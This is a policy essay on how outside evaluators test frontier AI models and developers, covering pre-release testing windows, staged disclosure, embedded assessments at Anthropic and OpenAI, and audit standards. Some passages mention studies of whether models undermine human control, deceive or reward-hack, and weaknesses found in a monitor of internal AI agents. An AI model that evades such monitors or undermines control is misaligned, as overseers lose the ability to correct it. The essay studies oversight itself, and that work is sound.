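Under the most developed proposals, the developer would give testers the model on a set date and launch it only after they have had it for an agreed period. AEF-1 is a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations, written by Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues (2025) for the AI Evaluator Forum. It reserves its longer testing period for "substantially novel systems" (as quoted by miclchen), so testers could spend less time on a small update.

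The EU Code also lets a developer skip outside evaluators if a new model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the full process. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the earlier model's, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and there must be no other reason to think it is more dangerous. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic considered no more capable overall than Fable 5, might have qualified. Exempting such models would leave testers more time for the ones that advance the frontier.

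Another, more worrying exemption lets a developer go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and couldn't appoint anyone qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. Testers are already overstretched, so this could happen often. A search of that length followed by an equally long evaluation would take eight weeks, about twice Anthropic's average gap between flagship releases in the first half of 2026, so developers would have to arrange testers before they knew much about the model.

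The main drawbacks are the staff time and delays that Charnock and colleagues describe. Testers can avoid some of the delay by building and debugging their tests on an early checkpoint, then running them on the final model in the last week.

Advance notice may help as much as extra days with the model. If METR had been warned about GPT-5.6 Sol, it could have started on the harder tasks it turned out to need. Signatories of the EU Code already have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. Their Model Reports, which go unredacted to the AI Office, must also describe how more advanced models may differ. If developers gave testers the same forecasts, the testers could prepare without seeing the unreleased model, though the forecasts could also reveal valuable plans to a competitor.

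Some companies or their representatives object to guaranteed time for outsiders. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, criticised a draft of the EU Code for going far beyond existing practice. It proposed relying on checks after launch, such as outside research and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). These are useful checks on the public product, but they would probably have missed the weakness SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals.

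Elon Musk proposed in September 2026 that companies test each other's models before release. According to Rubio-Licht, he named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies". Rivals have the computing power and expertise that independent testers lack, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, though those models were already public. A rival testing a model before launch would learn what it can do and when it is due, and would benefit from any delay its findings caused.

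Earlier testing also doesn't oblige developers to respond. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including mandatory fixes. Early findings do give developers more time to act voluntarily.

### GPT-6.2 Astra under a 20-day rule

A rule requiring developers to give an outside tester 20 business days with a frontier model before launch would have delayed GPT-6.2 Astra by two weeks. OpenAI released Astra on Tuesday 17 November 2026, 18 days after SecureBio got access on Friday 30 October. Excluding weekends and Veterans Day, SecureBio had 11 business days. Its twentieth would have been Monday 30 November, so OpenAI could have launched on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Sol, which shared Astra's card and release date, would presumably have been delayed too.

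OpenAI could instead have kept its launch date by handing over the model on 19 October. It isn't publicly known whether it had a version worth testing by then.

The table applies the rule to two earlier releases as well, using US federal holidays.

| Model | Handover | Actual release | Earliest release under the rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
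| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 24 February 2026 | 19 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 30 October 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 14 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, if a new version restarts the clock | 6 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 8 December 2026 | 21 days |

These are the first handovers that miclchen and SecureBio report, to METR for GPT-5 and to Apollo for Opus 4.6. The GPT-5 case shows that a company can meet the rule without delaying anything if it starts early enough.

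The last row of the table shows a problem with drafting such a rule. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, after SecureBio's first findings. If every new version restarted the clock, OpenAI's fix would have caused another week's delay, and a developer in that position might prefer to argue that the fault was harmless. A better rule would require retesting only what had changed. SecureBio's work on the updated versions took about a week, which would have fitted within the original 20 days.

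SecureBio found its most important fault early, so it would have spent the extra time looking for less obvious ones. Nobody knows how many there were. Apollo would have had a clearer use for the time, because it thought Opus 4.6 required new experiments.

A two-week delay would take up about 12% of a four-month earning period, and the loss would be smaller if all developers waited. A fixed delay also doesn't have to reduce the number of models a company releases. If OpenAI delayed every launch by two weeks and kept training successors in the meantime, it would still release models as often, although each would be two weeks older when customers got it.

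Rivals who don't wait are a bigger problem. In the first half of 2026, the six other major developers together released a flagship about every ten days, so OpenAI could expect one or two competing launches during a two-week wait. Any of them could take customers who would otherwise have chosen Astra. This is a good reason to apply the rule to every frontier developer rather than abandon it. A national law would still not cover foreign developers that don't sell in that country.

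### Documents before the model

Publishing the system card before the launch would help readers, but no one seems to have worked out a proposal for a fixed reading period. California and New York allow early publication but don't require it. Under the EU Code, a developer has to finish its safety framework at least two weeks before its model goes on the market, but the framework describes the company's methods and thresholds, not the new model's results.

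American securities law has a disclosure rule with no equivalent for AI. A company that prepares its stock-market listing confidentially must make its filings public at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. Analysts can then read the filings before anyone buys.

Mowshowitz published a review of GPT-6.2's card four days after it came out, and one of Fable 5.1's within nine days. With a ten-day reading period before launch, both reviews would have come out before the models did. Ten days would have been too short for the corrections to Astra's and Fable 5's cards, which took 19 and 16 days. Early publication would therefore mostly give people time to question a developer's interpretation, and would be less reliable for getting wrong numbers corrected.

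Publishing the card before launch has a low direct cost, but the developer would have to finish it sooner and reveal to competitors what its next model can do. Unless the developer also delayed the launch, testers would have less time. For GPT-6.2 Astra, a ten-day reading period would have begun on 7 November, one day after OpenAI gave SecureBio updated versions and before SecureBio's final report. The card published that day would have lacked some of its most useful outside evidence.

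This is the best objection to the idea. A developer could partly address it by publishing the card with a list of tests still under way and adding the results before launch. Readers would then need a copy with the additions marked, or they would have to read the card twice.

### A summary first, the detail later

Under layered disclosure, a developer would publish a few pages on release day telling people why it considers the model safe enough to release. It would then publish the complete test results, which specialists need for a full review, by a fixed date.

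The EU Code contains a version of this. A developer can send the AI Office its full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the office believes the developer is acting in good faith. The developer must first supply an interim report that justifies the decision to proceed and describes any material change in the wider risk landscape. The justification has to include the conditions under which it would no longer hold. Those conditions would be very useful to outside readers, but they don't get the interim report.

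Fifteen business days is three weeks, so at Anthropic's average pace of one flagship every 29 days, the full report would arrive about eight days before the next launch. That would be enough time to read the report, but not to act on much of it. The Code requires developers to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless they will release a more capable model in less than a month. At the current pace, many frontier models would no longer be their developer's most capable by the time a six-month update came due.

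Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, academics and civil-society groups, borrows a related idea from corporate reporting. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that companies should decide who a report is for and what decision it should inform before writing it. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, and Allison-Hope consults for it.

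They note that investors want to know how AI affects a company's finances, while governments need to know how it affects society and the economy. Civil-society groups look for harm to people, and AI researchers need evidence for their safety work. A benchmark score may help a researcher or a customer but mean little to an investor. They also borrow the accounting idea of materiality, under which a company must disclose a fact if omitting it could reasonably be expected to influence the reader's decision. They want disclosures on a regular, predictable schedule, so people have the information when they have to decide.

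Partnership on AI's draft recommendations cover what companies tell investors and others in financial and sustainability reports, so they aren't a template for system cards, but the principle transfers well. For a government deciding whether to object to a launch, a material summary would include which danger thresholds the model crossed, what got worse since the previous model, who did the testing and for how long. A virologist would need the questions, settings and human scores behind one of those results.

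Publishing separate documents for different readers also gives a company more chances to tell each group what they want to hear. Readers could spot what OpenAI's short overview of GPT-6 Astra left out only because the full card was already public. If the card had come three weeks later, the overview would have shaped the news coverage before readers could check it against the card. A developer might also miss its deadline for the second layer.

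Layering therefore seems safest when the summary and the details are published together, or when the details come out first and an outside specialist helps write the summary. Delaying the details is easier to justify when the reader is a regulator, who can demand the missing pages, than when the reader is the public.

### A limited group goes first

A developer can also release a model to a small group, watch how they use it, and open access gradually. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, releasing larger versions over nine months while it looked for misuse. In 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, and OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to vetted customers. If a model can find software flaws, a limited release also lets defenders repair their systems before attackers get it.

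This arrangement can give readers the time that the state laws don't guarantee. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A limited commercial release therefore triggers the duty to publish, and everyone else can read the report before they get the model, as Astra's first readers did.

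The developer loses sales during the restricted period, and companies with early access gain an advantage. Banks or software companies with early access to a strong hacking model can protect themselves while their smaller competitors wait. If the government chooses who gets early access, it also gains a great deal of influence over a private market.

Early customers are poor substitutes for reviewers, however. They have their own work to do, they may have signed confidentiality agreements, and a company can choose customers who are unlikely to criticise it. Developers could solve much of this problem by reserving places in the first group of users for independent researchers who are free to publish.

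### Spacing and batching releases

Companies could also agree to space out their launches. No one appears to have planned this in detail, but the crowded first week of September 2026 shows how it might work. If each company had waited at least a week after the previous one, Anthropic would still have launched on 1 September, but Meta would have waited until 8 September, Google until 15 September and OpenAI until 22 September. A tester covering all four would have had a week to start on each company's models, but OpenAI's launch would have been delayed by 19 days.

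Spacing out releases reduces the peaks in a tester's work but leaves the average load unchanged. It also creates a dispute over who goes first. If the companies took turns, one that was ready early would have to hold back a finished model for a rival that might be late.

Batching updates is easier because a company can do it alone. Microsoft has released most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month since 2003 so that its customers can plan for them. An AI developer could save its smaller updates for one release each quarter, with one set of documents. Reviewers would face fewer deadlines, but each batch would contain more changes, and safety fixes would have to be exempt. If every company chose the same week, testers would be worse off than they are now.

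An agreed calendar could also be illegal. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, and a promise to delay products closely resembles such an agreement, even if the motive is safety. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

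The subscribers' claim is only an allegation, and companies can lawfully reach similar decisions independently. But if companies shared a calendar, future plaintiffs could point to an explicit agreement, which these subscribers have to infer from public statements. Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded to a question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

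The antitrust objection is strong against private agreements between developers on launch dates. It is much weaker against a company that chooses to give testers more time, or against a law that imposes the same wait on everyone, since a developer can obey the law without its competitors' agreement.

### Internal use and Amodei's waiting period

METR and other critics of release-day checks are right that a longer wait before launch does nothing about a model that is dangerous inside the company. But launching sooner wouldn't remove that danger, because the company would keep using the model after launch and the public would start using it too. The wait does harm mainly by prolonging the company's exclusive use of the model and by keeping a useful defensive tool from everyone else.

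Some rules already require disclosure at times that don't depend on a model's release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that under SB 53, large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every quarter. California's lawmakers removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements, and the state's emergency office receives the summaries in confidence. Within a quarter, a developer could train a model and use it widely before the next summary is due. Signatories of the EU Code promise lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points they define in advance by time, computing power or stage of development. Such tests could reveal a danger months before a launch date is set.

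In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation requiring a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model internally to help build the next one. He is worried about the feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor. His plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

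The wait is two to three times as long as 20 business days, but it could cost less in sales because the basic idea does not require the company to keep the model from customers. It would slow research instead. If large steps in ability come about three and a half months apart, as Tunguz found, a new model could help develop its successor for only about two to seven weeks before that successor arrived. People and older models could continue the work, so progress would not slow in proportion to the lost time.

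The law's effect would depend largely on how lawmakers defined "much stronger". A company could divide a large improvement into several small ones, none of which triggered the wait. If the company sold the model during the wait, a competitor could use it for AI research while the company itself could not, unless the law also restricted customers. Outsiders would need to see what the company's researchers were running to know whether it was complying.

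David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The charge has some force against the plan as a whole, because Anthropic can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up, and officials who could block training might learn to rely on the largest companies for advice.

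The objection is less convincing against the waiting period. A company triggers the wait only by building a much stronger model, so the wait would burden the leaders most, including Anthropic, and give followers time to catch up. Lawmakers could answer more of the objection by exempting small developers that are far from the frontier and by having someone other than the companies decide when a model counts as much stronger.

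## Checking the company continuously instead of each model

A reviewer who starts over with every model spends much of the time learning things that were also true of the last one, such as how the developer trains its models, which monitors it uses on them and how to interpret its test scores. Under continuous assessment, reviewers learn these things once, keep their knowledge up to date all year, and check only what has changed when a new model arrives. They can also examine models the company uses but hasn't released, which should appeal to people who think release day is the wrong time to check.

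### When a check of the changes is enough

METR's check of Claude Mythos 5.1 worked partly this way. METR (2026) drew on a risk report it had published in May and on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had 10 business days of access to run a few tests of its own. METR published its summary on 1 September, the day the model came out. It called the assessment preliminary, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it.

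The amount of work this saves depends on how many models the company releases and how much they differ. Suppose a full review takes 8 person-weeks, checking only the changes takes 2, and a standing team needs another 50 person-weeks a year to keep up with the company.

| Models a year | Share needing a full review | Starting afresh each time | Standing team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | None | 96 person-weeks | 74 person-weeks |
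| 12 | 30% | 96 | 96 |
| 12 | 40% | 96 | 103 |
| 6 | None | 48 | 62 |

Anthropic's pace is about twelve models a year. At that pace, a standing team stops saving work once three models in ten need a full review. Between late May and the start of September, Anthropic documented five models and presented two of them as advancing its frontier. If both needed full reviews, the standing team would take slightly more work than starting afresh with each model. The case for continuous checking therefore can't rest on saved labour alone, but the team would still see internal models and controls that a release test would not cover.

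A small update can also change a model's behaviour substantially. A reviewer who looked only at what OpenAI meant to change in GPT-6.2 Astra could have missed the weakness that SecureBio found in the model's refusals. Reviewers who check an update therefore have to rerun old tests too.

Assessors also need to hear about changes as they happen. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw it automatically if any of them fails. Auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as a company's safety culture, at set intervals. A new release or serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor the public product for changes.

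### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest trial so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, just over 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They spent 28 person-weeks on it, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time.

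METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed figures on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), this access went beyond what METR had expected, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to run the unreleased models itself, and was not given access to do so.

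On 15 October, nine weeks into this work, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment and workspace. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risk, but it can require some redactions. Most of the 11 weeks came before the announcement, so the limits on that assessment may not reflect the access the six staff have now.

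METR's headline finding is that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. This finding applies to well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Brinsa reports that most, but not all, of the team shared the central judgement.

Part of the evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

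METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Employees reported much larger gains in their own work, saying on average in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even an accurate answer wouldn't show how fast the models improve, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the training run.

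Outsiders can't check how METR weighed all this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Bot Mutiny lists the removed material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR described the gaps in a table, but some were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

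Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is a serious one, because if METR had published a method for faster AI research, competitors could have used it, and people who want AI development to slow down would have had reason to object.

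Anthropic also dropped a planned check midway through the assessment. METR was going to look at how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but it had reached no conclusion when the check ended. This is arguably a worse loss than the redactions, because METR at least saw the redacted evidence.

### The August risk report

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in the spring. In that report, Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research to be very low. METR (2026) agreed, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It thought the report's argument was inadequate because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, counted one missing answer as a "no", and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research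 before it could do all of it. METR investigated that possibility at Anthropic that autumn.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

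METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public report's "less than two". Both phrases are accurate, but a reader of the public report would have thought Anthropic was further from two than it was, and only someone with both versions could have noticed this.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it assessed.

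Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended S-1, the filing a company makes before listing its shares, that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects the speed-up. Anthropic based its statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR's criticism was about models that existed in July, and the order of events doesn't show that the criticism prompted the filing.

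### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control in training, testing or internal use, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports |
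| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; later, probably, OpenAI's monitors | Its own findings, under the general terms |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire | Activity inside models, to help monitor and debug training | Lessons as the work proceeds; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

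Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under the publication terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee's warning may reach the public only as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

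According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the pilot will last six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce's staff will see raw chains of thought, many transcripts from training and testing, and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which outsiders know least about. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also tell the public what further access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed, which should make any obstruction visible.

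Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics think these terms fall well short. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Von Arx argues that talking with staff helps an assessor find its blind spots.

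OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the partners are credible, but he agrees that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

Even narrow access can reveal faults that a test of the finished model would miss. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. They found several in the version OpenAI had used up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified the repairs. Doing so would be an obvious next task for METR under a continuing arrangement.

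### Assessments and the release calendar

Anthropic launched models at least three times during METR's 11-week assessment: Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, and Sonnet 5.5. Haiku 5.5, which came out in October, was probably a fourth launch. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in the same period, then Sol and Luna. The table shows how many flagship releases to expect during each assessment at the average pace of early 2026.

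| Assessment | Length | Releases by the same developer | Releases by all seven major developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 78 days | 2.7 | 10 |
| Apollo at OpenAI | About 120 days | 3.4 | 15 |
| Transluce at OpenAI | 42 days | 1.2 | 5 |

A review of a single model would be far too late if two or three successors came out before it was finished. But METR was studying the company's rate of progress, so new models gave it more data. It published its answer one week after the work ended. Apollo's findings on whether OpenAI's training rewards subversion could also apply to several models, if OpenAI keeps training them in a similar way.

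METR's own result provides a test of that condition. Anthropic's average gap between flagship releases fell from 55 days in 2025 to 29 days in 2026. If its models now improve twice as fast, each release brings about as much improvement as 58 days did at the old pace, so the steps between models are about the same size as before. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times, each step equals 38 to 87 days of earlier progress. These figures are averages of benchmark performance, and a single model could still behave very differently from the last one.

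An assessor's general knowledge of the company would go out of date faster, though. In six months away from Anthropic, an assessor would miss about as much improvement as they used to miss in a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Checking companies continuously would take relatively few people. If assessors investigated four questions a year at each of the seven major developers, and each question took as much work as METR's did, they would need about 784 person-weeks a year, or roughly 17 people working full time. This estimate leaves out reviews of individual models, and the work requires people with rare skills whom all seven companies would trust with their secrets.

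### Assurance levels and the first audit duties

METR, Apollo and Transluce each negotiated their own terms, so outsiders can't easily tell how much to trust each assessment. Miles Brundage and colleagues tried to solve this problem in *Frontier AI Auditing* with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, proposed as the minimum for frontier AI |
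| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's word and consider risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take less for granted and examine more of the company's systems and decisions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's work at Anthropic included the access to private data and staff interviews that AAL-2 involves, but it covered only one kind of risk and relied on records that Anthropic chose to supply. A full audit under this design would also cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Nobody could yet guarantee that an audit would catch a company determined to deceive its auditors.

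Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, as American financial regulation does for accountants. The design has support from people who disagree on many other issues, including Dean Ball, the critic of release delays, although contributors did not have to endorse every claim. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce also contributed, and their organisations would probably get more work if companies adopted the design.

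The first requirements to hire auditors are much looser than this design. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that, according to a White House statement on 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards.

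These deadlines come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that the companies signed in September. Anthropic says the pledge is to work with independent "auditors or evaluators", so an arrangement like METR's may satisfy it. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling the accord, and finds the claim plausible.

Illinois will be the first American state to require annual audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). At Anthropic's recent pace, a company would release about a dozen flagship models each year. An annual audit could work well for the company's security and procedures, but someone would have to check the models released between audits.

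### Whether access produces evidence

An assessor can have access to a company's offices and systems without learning anything useful. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title and raises the question of how to ensure that such access produces useful results. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has also said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

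METR's record partly supports the objection. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR still wouldn't have been surprised by a speed-up of either 1.3x or 3x, and it writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. But the access did produce evidence that outsiders couldn't have got otherwise, including the difference between the public and private versions of the August report.

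Cotra stresses that there are no settled methods for measuring loss-of-control risk. This is a deeper difficulty, because an auditor needs a standard to audit against. Cotra adds that nobody can confidently put an upper limit on the risk for even the next few months, because AI research might suddenly speed up. Cotra would rather have outside investigators form hypotheses about the risks and find inventive ways to test them.

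One reply is that many useful checks don't depend on a science of loss of control. An auditor can establish whether a company encrypted its model files, whether its monitors cover every internal agent, or whether someone counted a missing survey answer as a "no". These checks can't show that a model is safe, but a company that fails them has a problem whatever researchers eventually conclude about loss of control.

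Cotra's demand for public evidence is harder to meet. Cotra cites METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack as a good example, because a careful reader of that report can interpret the events about as well as Cotra can. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks later, left out most of its best evidence. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". An investigation of a past incident may be easier to publish than one of a company's current research methods, which competitors would want to copy.

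### Trusting the assessors

Assessors who rely on a company for access have a reason not to offend it. METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing power and must approve the staff Transluce sends, though Transluce takes no fee.

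The companies also want to hire the people who assess them. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job with the company and declined its offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. It is by design the least independent of the four assessments, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

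Disclosure and unpaid work reduce these conflicts, but the company can still end the arrangement. A legal right of access would address that problem more directly. METR's published criticism is some evidence that it hasn't become lenient. METR called the February report's evidence inadequate, questioned the wording of the August report and publicised the redactions. Anthropic gave it wider access in October, after the first of these criticisms.

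Academics and journalists have less to work with. On the day METR published its assessment, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. No journalist could have checked that figure against the redacted evidence. An academic could examine METR's public statistics, but couldn't say whether the hidden measures supported a figure closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. Continuous checking could even leave academics and journalists worse off if companies treated an assessor's approval as a substitute for publishing evidence.

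Companies could reduce the need for trust by letting a second assessor, chosen by someone else, read the same redacted evidence and publish its own conclusion. They could also put an expiry date on redactions. Details of how Anthropic sped up its research in October 2026 may be valuable to competitors now, but much less so once they have caught up. If Anthropic released those details after a year, academics could check whether METR had judged the evidence well, and would know how far to trust its next assessment.
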